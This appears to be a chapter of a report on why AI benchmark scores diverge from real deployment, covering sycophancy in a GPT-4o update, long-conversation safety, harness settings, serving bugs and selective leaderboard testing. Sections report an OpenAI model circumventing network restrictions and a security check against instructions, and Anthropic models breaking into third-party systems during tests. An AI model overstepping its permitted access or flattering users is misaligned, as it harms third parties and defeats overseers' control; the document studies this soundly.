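Tests with simulated users don't show whether models also struggle with the questions real people ask. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used threads of questions from real patients, and all the models did worse after the first question. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, while the older GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may simply be harder, which this comparison can't rule out.

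The result also shows why a vendor should publish both scores instead of the difference between them, since the model with the smaller drop can still be the weaker one. GPT-5 lost twice as much as GPT-4o but remained the better model throughout. *ToolTurns* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks with tools. Claude Opus 4.8 fell 6.1 points, from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up, while GPT-5.4-mini fell only 2.1 points, from 57.6%.

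A model's behaviour can also change with the purpose of a question, even if the user sends only one complete message. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, wrote six scenarios in which companies' use of generative AI was correlated with a business outcome, but the data couldn't show that one caused the other. He presented each to four models, either for academic scrutiny or with a request for practical advice. An answer counted as cautious if it said the data did not establish a cause, gave specific reasons and proposed a way to find out.

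Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic answers were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of the practical ones. The models included GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When Okumura asked them to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, they gave cautious answers in 71% to 100% of cases, so they were evidently able to identify the problem. The test covered only six scenarios on one subject, and someone who asks for a recommendation does want one. Still, a vendor that tested caution with exam-style questions could truthfully report a score near 100%, even though a manager asking for advice would seldom get a cautious answer.

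Evidence on language is thinner. The British trial by Bean and colleagues admitted only English speakers. The evaluation of 83 languages mentioned earlier found that models do worse in some of them, but that loss can't be added to the 61 points lost in the British trial. The two losses might overlap, since a case that fails because the user left out a symptom counts as only one failure even if the language would also have caused it to fail. They might also compound, if a model that struggles with a language is worse at noticing what the user has left out. A vendor could test conversations in English and single questions in Tamil, list both conditions as covered, and still know little about how its model handles conversations in Tamil.

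### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their own interests. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

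OpenAI had run its usual sets of test prompts on the update, and the results "generally looked good". It had also given the update to a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

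None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process.

Unlike the medical benchmark, the small user trial involved real people writing their own prompts in their own conversations. But OpenAI measured whether users approved, through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Flattery tends to win approval, so the trial was likely to favour the fault it needed to detect. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings, which it thinks probably contributed to the problem.

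A statement of test conditions for this update could truthfully have said that the company had tested it with real users in ordinary conversations, but this would have reassured buyers without good reason. The form Raman and colleagues propose is better here because it also covers what outcome the test measures.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, though the levels were still substantial. The audit's results also differed greatly between the public chat interface and the programming interface that researchers normally use for automated tests, so a vendor's score from one may not hold for the other.

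### Safeguards in long conversations

A conversation can last far longer than the few messages in these experiments. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

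That October, OpenAI began to report more relevant tests in an addendum to GPT-5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), with new sets of test cases on emotional reliance and mental health. The company also changed the conditions of use, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* mentions reminders to take a break during long sessions. According to City AM's *ChatGPT: OpenAI's safety upgrade offers an illusion of care*, the company put GPT-5's reliability at over 95% even in longer, more complex conversations.

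In May 2026, OpenAI reported results from tests in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. After an update, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In a second set of tests, which spread the warning signs over separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others.

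These are relative gains, and the company did not publish the rates before or after the update. No rate can exceed 100%, so a rate that rose by half can't have started above 67%. Before the update, then, the model failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The rate after the update can't be worked out from the relative gain alone. It would be 90% if the model started at 60%, but only 45% if it started at 30%.

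OpenAI designed these conversations to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use is surely much lower. The earlier figure of 95% came from different tests on an earlier model, and both results may be accurate. But readers would form very different ideas of how safe a long conversation with ChatGPT is depending on which result they saw, and the difference between the results may come mostly from which conversations OpenAI chose to include.

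Results from outside tests are similarly mixed. Mpathic, a company in Seattle, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios reported in May 2026 that the leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. In August, Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) covered a larger test in which the non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been obvious.

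Fifteen turns is a long conversation by the standards of most benchmarks, but it may be much shorter than the "many messages over a long period" that worried OpenAI. The company's own results from May don't resolve this, because OpenAI did not say how many messages its long conversations contained. It also did not say which languages they were in.

OpenAI has reported tests of emotional reliance, mental health, long conversations and risk spread over several conversations, though one company's reports can't show how common such tests are among vendors. The May tests measured how often the model gave the intended reply, but not what a person in distress did after reading it.

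## Language models: serving systems, tools and long tasks

A language model's answer also depends on hardware and software that the vendor controls. Servers route each message to one of several kinds of chip. Software adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally don't see. A setting influences how long the model reasons before it replies. In an agentic task, software also determines which tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work it can still read. The vendor can change any of these without changing the model's name.

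The formula for the evaluation–deployment gap treats a score as a property of $f$. Here $f$ has to stand for a model and its settings together, because nobody can run a model without some settings.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without earlier reasoning

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. It plays through a harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests.

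The foundation's standard harness is deliberately plain, so that every model plays under the same conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to this harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness began deleting the oldest part of it too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

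OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but the ARC Prize foundation found a similar jump when it tested a later model itself. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives that model 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on an adapted one that keeps the model's reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports corresponding scores of 70.3% and 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and 49.8% and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

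The choice of harness can also decide which model looks best. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI could truthfully advertise a perfect score using a different harness.

The result a buyer should use depends on the buyer's software. A company that uses GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's coding product gets something close to the adapted harness. A company that has written its own software, and discards the model's reasoning to keep things simple, may be closer to the standard one. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

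The effect of one setting can also depend on another. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort, the setting for how much it thinks before acting. On the adapted harness, the range was only 96.7% to 99.9%. Someone who had tested only the adapted harness would have concluded that effort hardly matters, which could have seriously misled a customer whose software resembled the standard harness.

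### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Settings can also change by accident after the vendor has finished testing. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains how three faults in the company's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

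The second began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking among the likely ones. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors.

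The third fault affected how tokens were picked. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for some workloads the method returned completely wrong ones. A workaround that Anthropic had written in December 2024 for a different symptom had been hiding this. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the software sometimes failed to consider the most probable token. Whether this happened could depend on irrelevant details, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

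Anthropic published the share of traffic affected only for the routing error:

| Where customers used Sonnet 4 | Share affected by the routing error |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, at first | About 0.8% of requests |
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour (31 August) | 16% of requests |
| Claude Code, the company's programming tool | About 30% of users had at least one misrouted message |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% of requests |
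| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% of requests |

At the peak, a request sent directly to Anthropic was roughly 90 times as likely to be misrouted as one sent through Amazon, even though the model was the same. An outside evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 on Google's service would have found almost nothing wrong.

The 0.8% and the 30% also show how much the error rate depends on whether one counts requests or users. If requests had been misrouted at random at the initial rate, someone who sent 45 would have had about a 30% chance of at least one bad answer. But the errors were clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server as the first. Some people therefore had a poor session from start to finish while others noticed nothing. On 9 September, Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) described the problem as affecting "a small percentage"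 of Sonnet 4 requests, which was fair for most of August but not for the worst hour.

Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes helped hide all this from the company's evaluations. The evaluations also didn't run continuously on the systems that served customers, and a test that reaches a correctly configured server can't show that other requests are going elsewhere. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints rose, but nobody connected them to the change at first. Privacy controls slowed the investigation further. According to a passage quoted by Willison, engineers have limited access to users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. As a result, they often couldn't see the bad answers they were trying to reproduce.

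Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty configuration and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems, and began building tools to investigate complaints without weakening privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software developer who objected that the company seemed to have no automated tests of individual components, and that it was relying even more on evaluations after evaluations had missed the problem.

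### Three product changes in 2026

The problems in spring 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products. They came from changes Anthropic made deliberately, though one contained a bug.

| Change | In force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned to an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, making Claude forgetful and repetitive |
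| Instruction in the system prompt to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

At least one of the changes was in force for 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April. Anthropic did not report what share of traffic any of them affected. It said only that each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. It began investigating complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

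In Anthropic's tests of the first change, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The company judged the exchange worthwhile, but its tests hadn't measured whether users preferred speed or intelligence. It told users about the new default in the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. When users said that they would rather wait for better answers, the company reversed the decision.

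The bug in the second change is a better example of a missing condition. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when someone came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead it kept deleting all but the latest piece for the rest of the session. Claude then had to work without the reasoning behind its earlier actions, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the ARC Prize's standard harness. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a long idle period, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. One of them suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had.

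In the third change, the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic found no decline in several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A loss that small is easy to miss. If a model solves 80% of tasks under one prompt and 77% under another, a test needs roughly 2,900 tasks per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running the same tasks under both prompts reduces that number, but many benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks.

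Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to release riskier changes gradually and to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. Having staff use that version is probably the easiest way to make a test more like real use.

Customers had noticed the decline well before Anthropic explained it. Fortune covered their complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its account (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash over reports of performance*). In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company denied that it hadn't been open with users and said it had documented the causes "in full". Anthropic did describe the causes in detail, but customers couldn't learn how likely it was that a given piece of work from March had suffered.

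The changes didn't affect Anthropic's developer interface, so any benchmark scores that outsiders obtained through it would have stayed accurate for that interface. But they would have been misleading for someone using Claude Code, even though the model was identical. A statement of test conditions for a product like this would need to include the product's name, its version, the effort setting and a date.

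### A model that kept trying for an hour

A model that works unattended for hours can do things that it has no time to do in a short test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. When a limited group inside the company used it under monitoring, it behaved in ways that none of the pre-deployment tests had revealed.

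In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions called for submissions on a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its network restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and then posted its results on the website. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Several later record-setting entries built on it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the source.

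In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given, and worked around a security check that blocked its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time wasn't enough, because steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access after incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, because its models had remembered them less well as a run went on. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can stop it. Then it restored access for limited internal use.

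The company concluded from this that an evaluation "should reflect the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment", meaning that test tasks should resemble real ones and last as long. This case supports that conclusion, because the model needed an hour to get around its restrictions. A 30-minute test would have recorded a model that stayed within them, and repeating that test a thousand times would probably have given the same result.

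The evidence that the new safeguards work is more limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of its misaligned actions and missed only minor ones. It gave no rates, and acknowledged that the model doesn't always repeat its actions when a situation is replayed. Tests built from past failures are also best at catching failures of the same kind. Several weeks after restoring access, though, the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

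### Tests that were connected to real systems

OpenAI's model had to find a way out of a restricted environment. In some cybersecurity tests in 2026, the environment was open from the start, but the people running the tests didn't know it.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models mistook the real setting for a test, the reverse of evaluation awareness, and broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that the setting was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions.

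Requiring vendors to describe their tests can reveal what they know about them, but these incidents show that it can't reveal mistakes they haven't noticed. If Anthropic had published its test conditions beforehand, it would presumably have listed a simulated network, in good faith, and been wrong. Someone also has to check the conditions, for example by confirming from outside the test that the network is closed.

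### Practice cases and hidden cases

Like a vendor evaluating its own system, an agent that does engineering work chooses which cases to test and decides when the result is good enough, and its user then applies the work to other cases. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such work holds up. It gave 14 models 26 tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, speeding up database software and reconstructing machine parts from drawings. Each model attempted every task eight times, with 4 to 18 hours per attempt.

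The agents had practice cases or data to guide them, but couldn't see the hidden cases that determined their score. A score of 0% matches the solution the agent starts with, and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result. In the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could score finished work on both sets of cases, it scored 18 points higher on the practice cases. They call this difference the deployment gap, although the work was not deployed and the hidden cases are still a test.

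How large the gap was depended on how the two sets of cases were related:

| Relation between practice and hidden cases | Average gap | How much of it the agents predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 10.6 points | About a fifth |
| Practice cases supplied with their answers | 20.9 points | About half |
| Different by design | 23.8 points | About a quarter |

Two tasks, which required solutions that would work on new machines or in new regions, account for much of the overall figure. Their practice scores were 67 to 70 points too high, and without these two tasks the average gap is 12 points. In five of the nine tasks whose practice and hidden cases were drawn in the same way, the gap was at most 3.1 points. As with the handwriting model that failed on a new language, most of the risk comes from conditions that differ from those in the test. In the software tasks, however, one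 attempt in seven passed every practice check but scored zero on the hidden cases, sometimes even when both sets came from the same source.

When the researchers asked each model to forecast its hidden scores from a log of its work, all 14 overestimated them, by 21 points on average. In half of the runs, the agent had mentioned a risk that its work wouldn't generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the others.

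More testing of the same kind didn't help either. On two tasks, the researchers gave agents another hour and told some of them to check every change against the practice cases. Those agents were more cautious about submitting changes, but their hidden scores were no better than those of agents given a neutral instruction. The checks could only catch problems that the practice cases covered. A vendor that responds to a disappointing launch by running its old test set more often should expect a similar result.

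Practice scores put the 14 models in nearly the same order as the hidden scores did, but were much less reliable for predicting results. The exception to the ordering was Gemini 4 Argon, whose practice scores were 35 points too high. On practice cases alone, it would have placed fifth instead of eighth. In one task it rebuilt the example parts perfectly, then left out features of similar parts it hadn't seen. A buyer choosing between vendors can therefore learn something from tests on familiar cases, unless one vendor has fitted its product to those cases more closely than the others.

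These results don't show how large the gap would be in ordinary engineering work. Cole and colleagues kept only 26 of roughly 400 tasks that had passed automated checks, and rejected any that a leading agent already did well on. Task authors also chose how far the hidden cases would differ from the practice cases. Tests this long are expensive. Eight attempts at all 26 tasks cost about $22,000 in model charges for Claude Fable 5.2 alone, more than four times what Laban and colleagues spent on their simulated conversations with 15 models.

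The time limit is also an operating condition, and it can affect scores even when agents don't reach it. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had four hours to design an aircraft in some runs and eight in others. It scored 14.3 points higher with the longer limit, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the shorter limit, it often stopped after about an hour. Other models responded differently, so the limit also affected the models' ranking. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points when both had an eighth of the full time or less, but trailed it by 10 points when both had the full time.

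## Why conditions are left out: commercial interest and the difficulty of testing

A vendor may leave out an operating condition because a poor result would reduce its sales, or because the condition is expensive, unethical or impossible to test. What a duty to disclose could achieve depends partly on which reason is more common.

If vendors leave out conditions because of commercial interest, the omissions should make their products look better than they are, and outside evaluators should leave out fewer conditions. If vendors leave out conditions because they are difficult to test, outside evaluators should leave out the same ones.

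Neither prediction cleanly separates commercial interest from the difficulty of testing, because conditions that are hard to test are often hard for the product too. Fog, for example, is expensive to test a car in because it is rare, and it also makes driving harder. A vendor that skipped fog purely to save money would still publish a flattering score. Outsiders may also leave out a condition only because the vendor won't share the data they need, so an omission that looks like the result of difficulty may come from the vendor's choice.

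### Showing only the best results

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) analyses a researcher who collects observations and shows only the highest ones to an evaluator, who decides whether to accept something such as a new treatment. One of its everyday examples is an exam in which the student picks the questions from a larger batch. A vendor that tests its product at ten hospitals and publishes only the best result is selecting evidence in the same way.

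Suppose a vendor has ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true score of 80%. Chance moves each test score up or down, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

$$80 + 1.54 \times 3 \approx 84.6$$

The vendor can truthfully report that its model scored 84.6%, but the figure is 4.6 points too high. With two variants the average excess would be 1.7 points, and with 27 it would be 6.

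A buyer who knows about the ten variants can subtract the 4.6 points. More surprisingly, Di Tillio and colleagues find that this buyer may be better informed than one who sees a single score from a single test. The highest of ten scores varies less from one occasion to the next than a single score does, at least when the errors follow a normal distribution. The table shows this for the example, where the typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the buyer's estimate and the true score.

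| What the vendor publishes | What the buyer assumes | Typical error of the buyer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The only score it has | One variant | 3.0 points |
| The best of ten | Ten variants | 1.8 points |
| Either of these, with equal probability | Can't tell which | 3.4 points |
| The best of ten | One variant | 4.9 points |

Having all ten scores would be even better, because their average would typically be off by only about one point. But knowing the number of variants is enough to remove most of the harm, so a statement of test conditions should include how many variants the vendor tried, as well as what it tried them on.

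The benefit depends on how the errors are distributed. Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection always hurts the evaluator if the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which unusually high results are more common. They also find that uncertainty about the number of observations tends to hurt the evaluator. An evaluator who can forbid selection may still do better to allow it, because a researcher who can choose what to show has more reason to collect evidence. This resembles the earlier objection that compulsory disclosure could discourage testing.

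Choosing the best hospital causes an error that is harder to correct than the one from choosing a lucky score. If a product's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten hospitals will again be about 4.6 points above the average. Retesting there won't lower the figure, because it is correct for that hospital.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), by the same three economists, cites a real case of this, documented by Allcott. A company ran 111 trials of an energy-saving programme with local utilities across the United States. The early trials tended to take place where the programme worked best, and the measured effect declined at later sites. Although the trials covered more than 8 million people, it was hard to tell how well the programme would work for the whole population.

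People don't seem to correct for selection as well as the theory assumes. In an experiment also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) had some players select evidence and others evaluate it. The selectors behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly. Being able to manipulate the evidence always helped the selectors, whereas in theory it sometimes hurts them because wary evaluators discount what they see.

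### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard.

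"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants of their models on Chatbot Arena, and that only the variant a company chose to release needed to appear on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, it counted ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 including the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories.

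Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. Singh and colleagues had also simulated private testing and found that it raised scores by about 100 points, though their text is inconsistent, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It calculated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private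 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in.

Chance can account for the 17-point gap between the identical copies, as LMArena says, but a company with many variants can pick the one that scored highest by luck. The copies' margins of error, about ±21 points, imply a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes would shrink this error, which fits LMArena's lower figure. The gain from luck is therefore real but temporary, and probably much smaller than 100 points.

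New votes don't remove the advantage if the variants really differ. LMArena considers this a good thing, because the leaderboard helps companies find their best models. However, the winning variant is the one Chatbot Arena voters like best, and a hospital or law firm may ask very different questions.

The two sides also disagree about whether the testing was fair. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. In its initial response, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. Willison was disappointed that the response didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and keep the unreleased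 models' scores private.

Meta may have had good reasons to test 27 variants. As Singh and colleagues note, developers commonly finish with several candidates and have to choose one. But difficulty can't explain why the number is missing from the published result. Meta knows the number, could easily state it, and looks better without it. The case also shows that outside testing doesn't prevent selection if vendors can decide which results become public.

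### What developers and outsiders report

Comparing vendors' reports with outsiders' is the most direct way to check the two predictions. Reuel and colleagues did this for evaluations of AI models' social impact. They rated reports from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers' release reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers collected the sources. They found outside evaluations by searching for each topic, whereas a developer's general report scored zero on every topic it left out. They also rated how much detail the reports gave, not how good the tests were.

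The results for individual topics are more useful:

- Environmental costs: developers' reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. They had managed to report these costs before, so difficulty is a poor explanation. One developer told the researchers that "the environment has become a touchy subject".
- Bias: developers' reporting declined while outsiders covered the topic in detail, as the interest explanation predicts. One interviewee said that bias was something companies downplayed in the current political climate, but another said that no evaluations existed for it.
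- Data and content moderation work: only about 8% of developers' reports covered the conditions of the people who do this work, and outsiders barely covered it either. Reuel and colleagues blame a lack of reliable methods. But outsiders also need facts that only the developer has, such as how many people it employed and in which countries.
- Sensitive content, such as hate speech: this topic got the most consistent attention from both groups. Interviewees said that companies worry about their reputations and that this kind of content is easier to measure than most of the other topics.

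The interviews by Reuel and colleagues more directly support commercial interest as an explanation. One developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Other interviewees described a shortage of staff and good methods. Reuel and colleagues conclude that commercial interest and the difficulty of testing both contribute, but they interviewed only ten people.

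Social impact also overlaps only partly with operating conditions. Differences in performance between groups of users belong to both subjects, but carbon emissions and the treatment of content moderators have no bearing on whether a product will work in a particular clinic. The study shows that developers stop reporting some things when their incentives change, but it can't show how often this happens with scanners, languages or the length of a conversation.

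### Cost, privacy, ethics and unknown uses

Companies that build products on language models have good reason to find out whether those products work, even if they never publish the results, but many struggle to do so. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who develop such products. Their methods ranged from using the product and judging it by feel to more formal evaluation. Some teams collected results but couldn't use them to improve the product, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model.

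Large companies have similar problems. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of teams at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. It found that manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort and that only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms. They also cite research showing that the same test can give different results on different runs, and that paying people to label correct answers can be prohibitively expensive. Commercial interest explains little of this, because a team gains nothing by hiding its product's faults from itself.

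Cost and interest are hard to separate, however, because what counts as too expensive depends on what the vendor would gain. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that as models improve, only questions written by scarce experts can still tell the best ones apart, and that the cost of these questions rises faster and faster. Most of the benefit goes to people other than the company that pays for the test. If a company receives a share $\alpha$ of the value $V$ of a test that costs $C$, it will run the test only if

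$$\alpha V > C$$

Suppose a test costs $1 million and is worth $3 million in total to everyone who benefits. The test is worth running, but a vendor that receives a fifth of the value would gain only $600,000 and would skip it. The vendor could honestly say that the test was too expensive, and a subsidy of $400,000 would be enough to persuade it to run the test.

Privacy also limits testing, because the most realistic test cases are real patients' scans and real users' conversations, which vendors often aren't allowed to inspect freely. In 2025, for example, privacy controls slowed Anthropic's own search for faults. Outsiders usually have even less access to this data.

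Some tests would be unethical for anyone to run. A company can't drive a car at a real child to see whether it brakes, or recruit people in a suicidal crisis to find out which chatbot replies make them worse. Outsiders have to use substitutes too. Bean and colleagues gave healthy volunteers written symptoms, and the clinicians who worked with Mpathic acted out conversations about suicide. These tests miss some of the same features of real use that vendors' tests miss, as we would expect if conditions are left out because they are hard to test.

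Vendors of general-purpose models also can't know every way customers will use their models. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluating a finished product takes knowledge of its setting that the developer of the underlying model often lacks. That is a good reason for a developer not to have tested its model in, say, a Tamil-speaking maternity clinic, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells a chatbot to maternity clinics would skip the test.

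### Rare conditions and failures

Some omissions come down to arithmetic. If a system fails in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases without failing is $(1-p)^n$. A failure rate is compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, unless it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest compatible rate is therefore

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

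For ten cases, this limit is 26%, so a vendor that tested its device on ten infants and saw no failures can't rule out that it fails for one infant in four. A hundred cases without a failure lower the limit to 3%, and it takes 299 to get below 1%. If the condition affects one patient in a hundred, a hospital would have to see about 30,000 patients to collect that many. Vendors can speed this up by searching archives for the right cases, but many rare events aren't recorded in any archive.

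Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the test miles needed to compare a self-driving car with human drivers at 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
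|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than people's, if it has no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car's rate is 20% lower than people's (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 500 years to cover 11 billion. All the companies that tested in California in the last year of disengagement reports together drove a little over 9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock stress that the mileage required is as much of an obstacle for outside testers as for developers.

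A decade later, Waymo has only just approached the lowest mileage figure for deaths. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. Waymo accumulated those miles by running a commercial service, so no test before release could have supplied this evidence.

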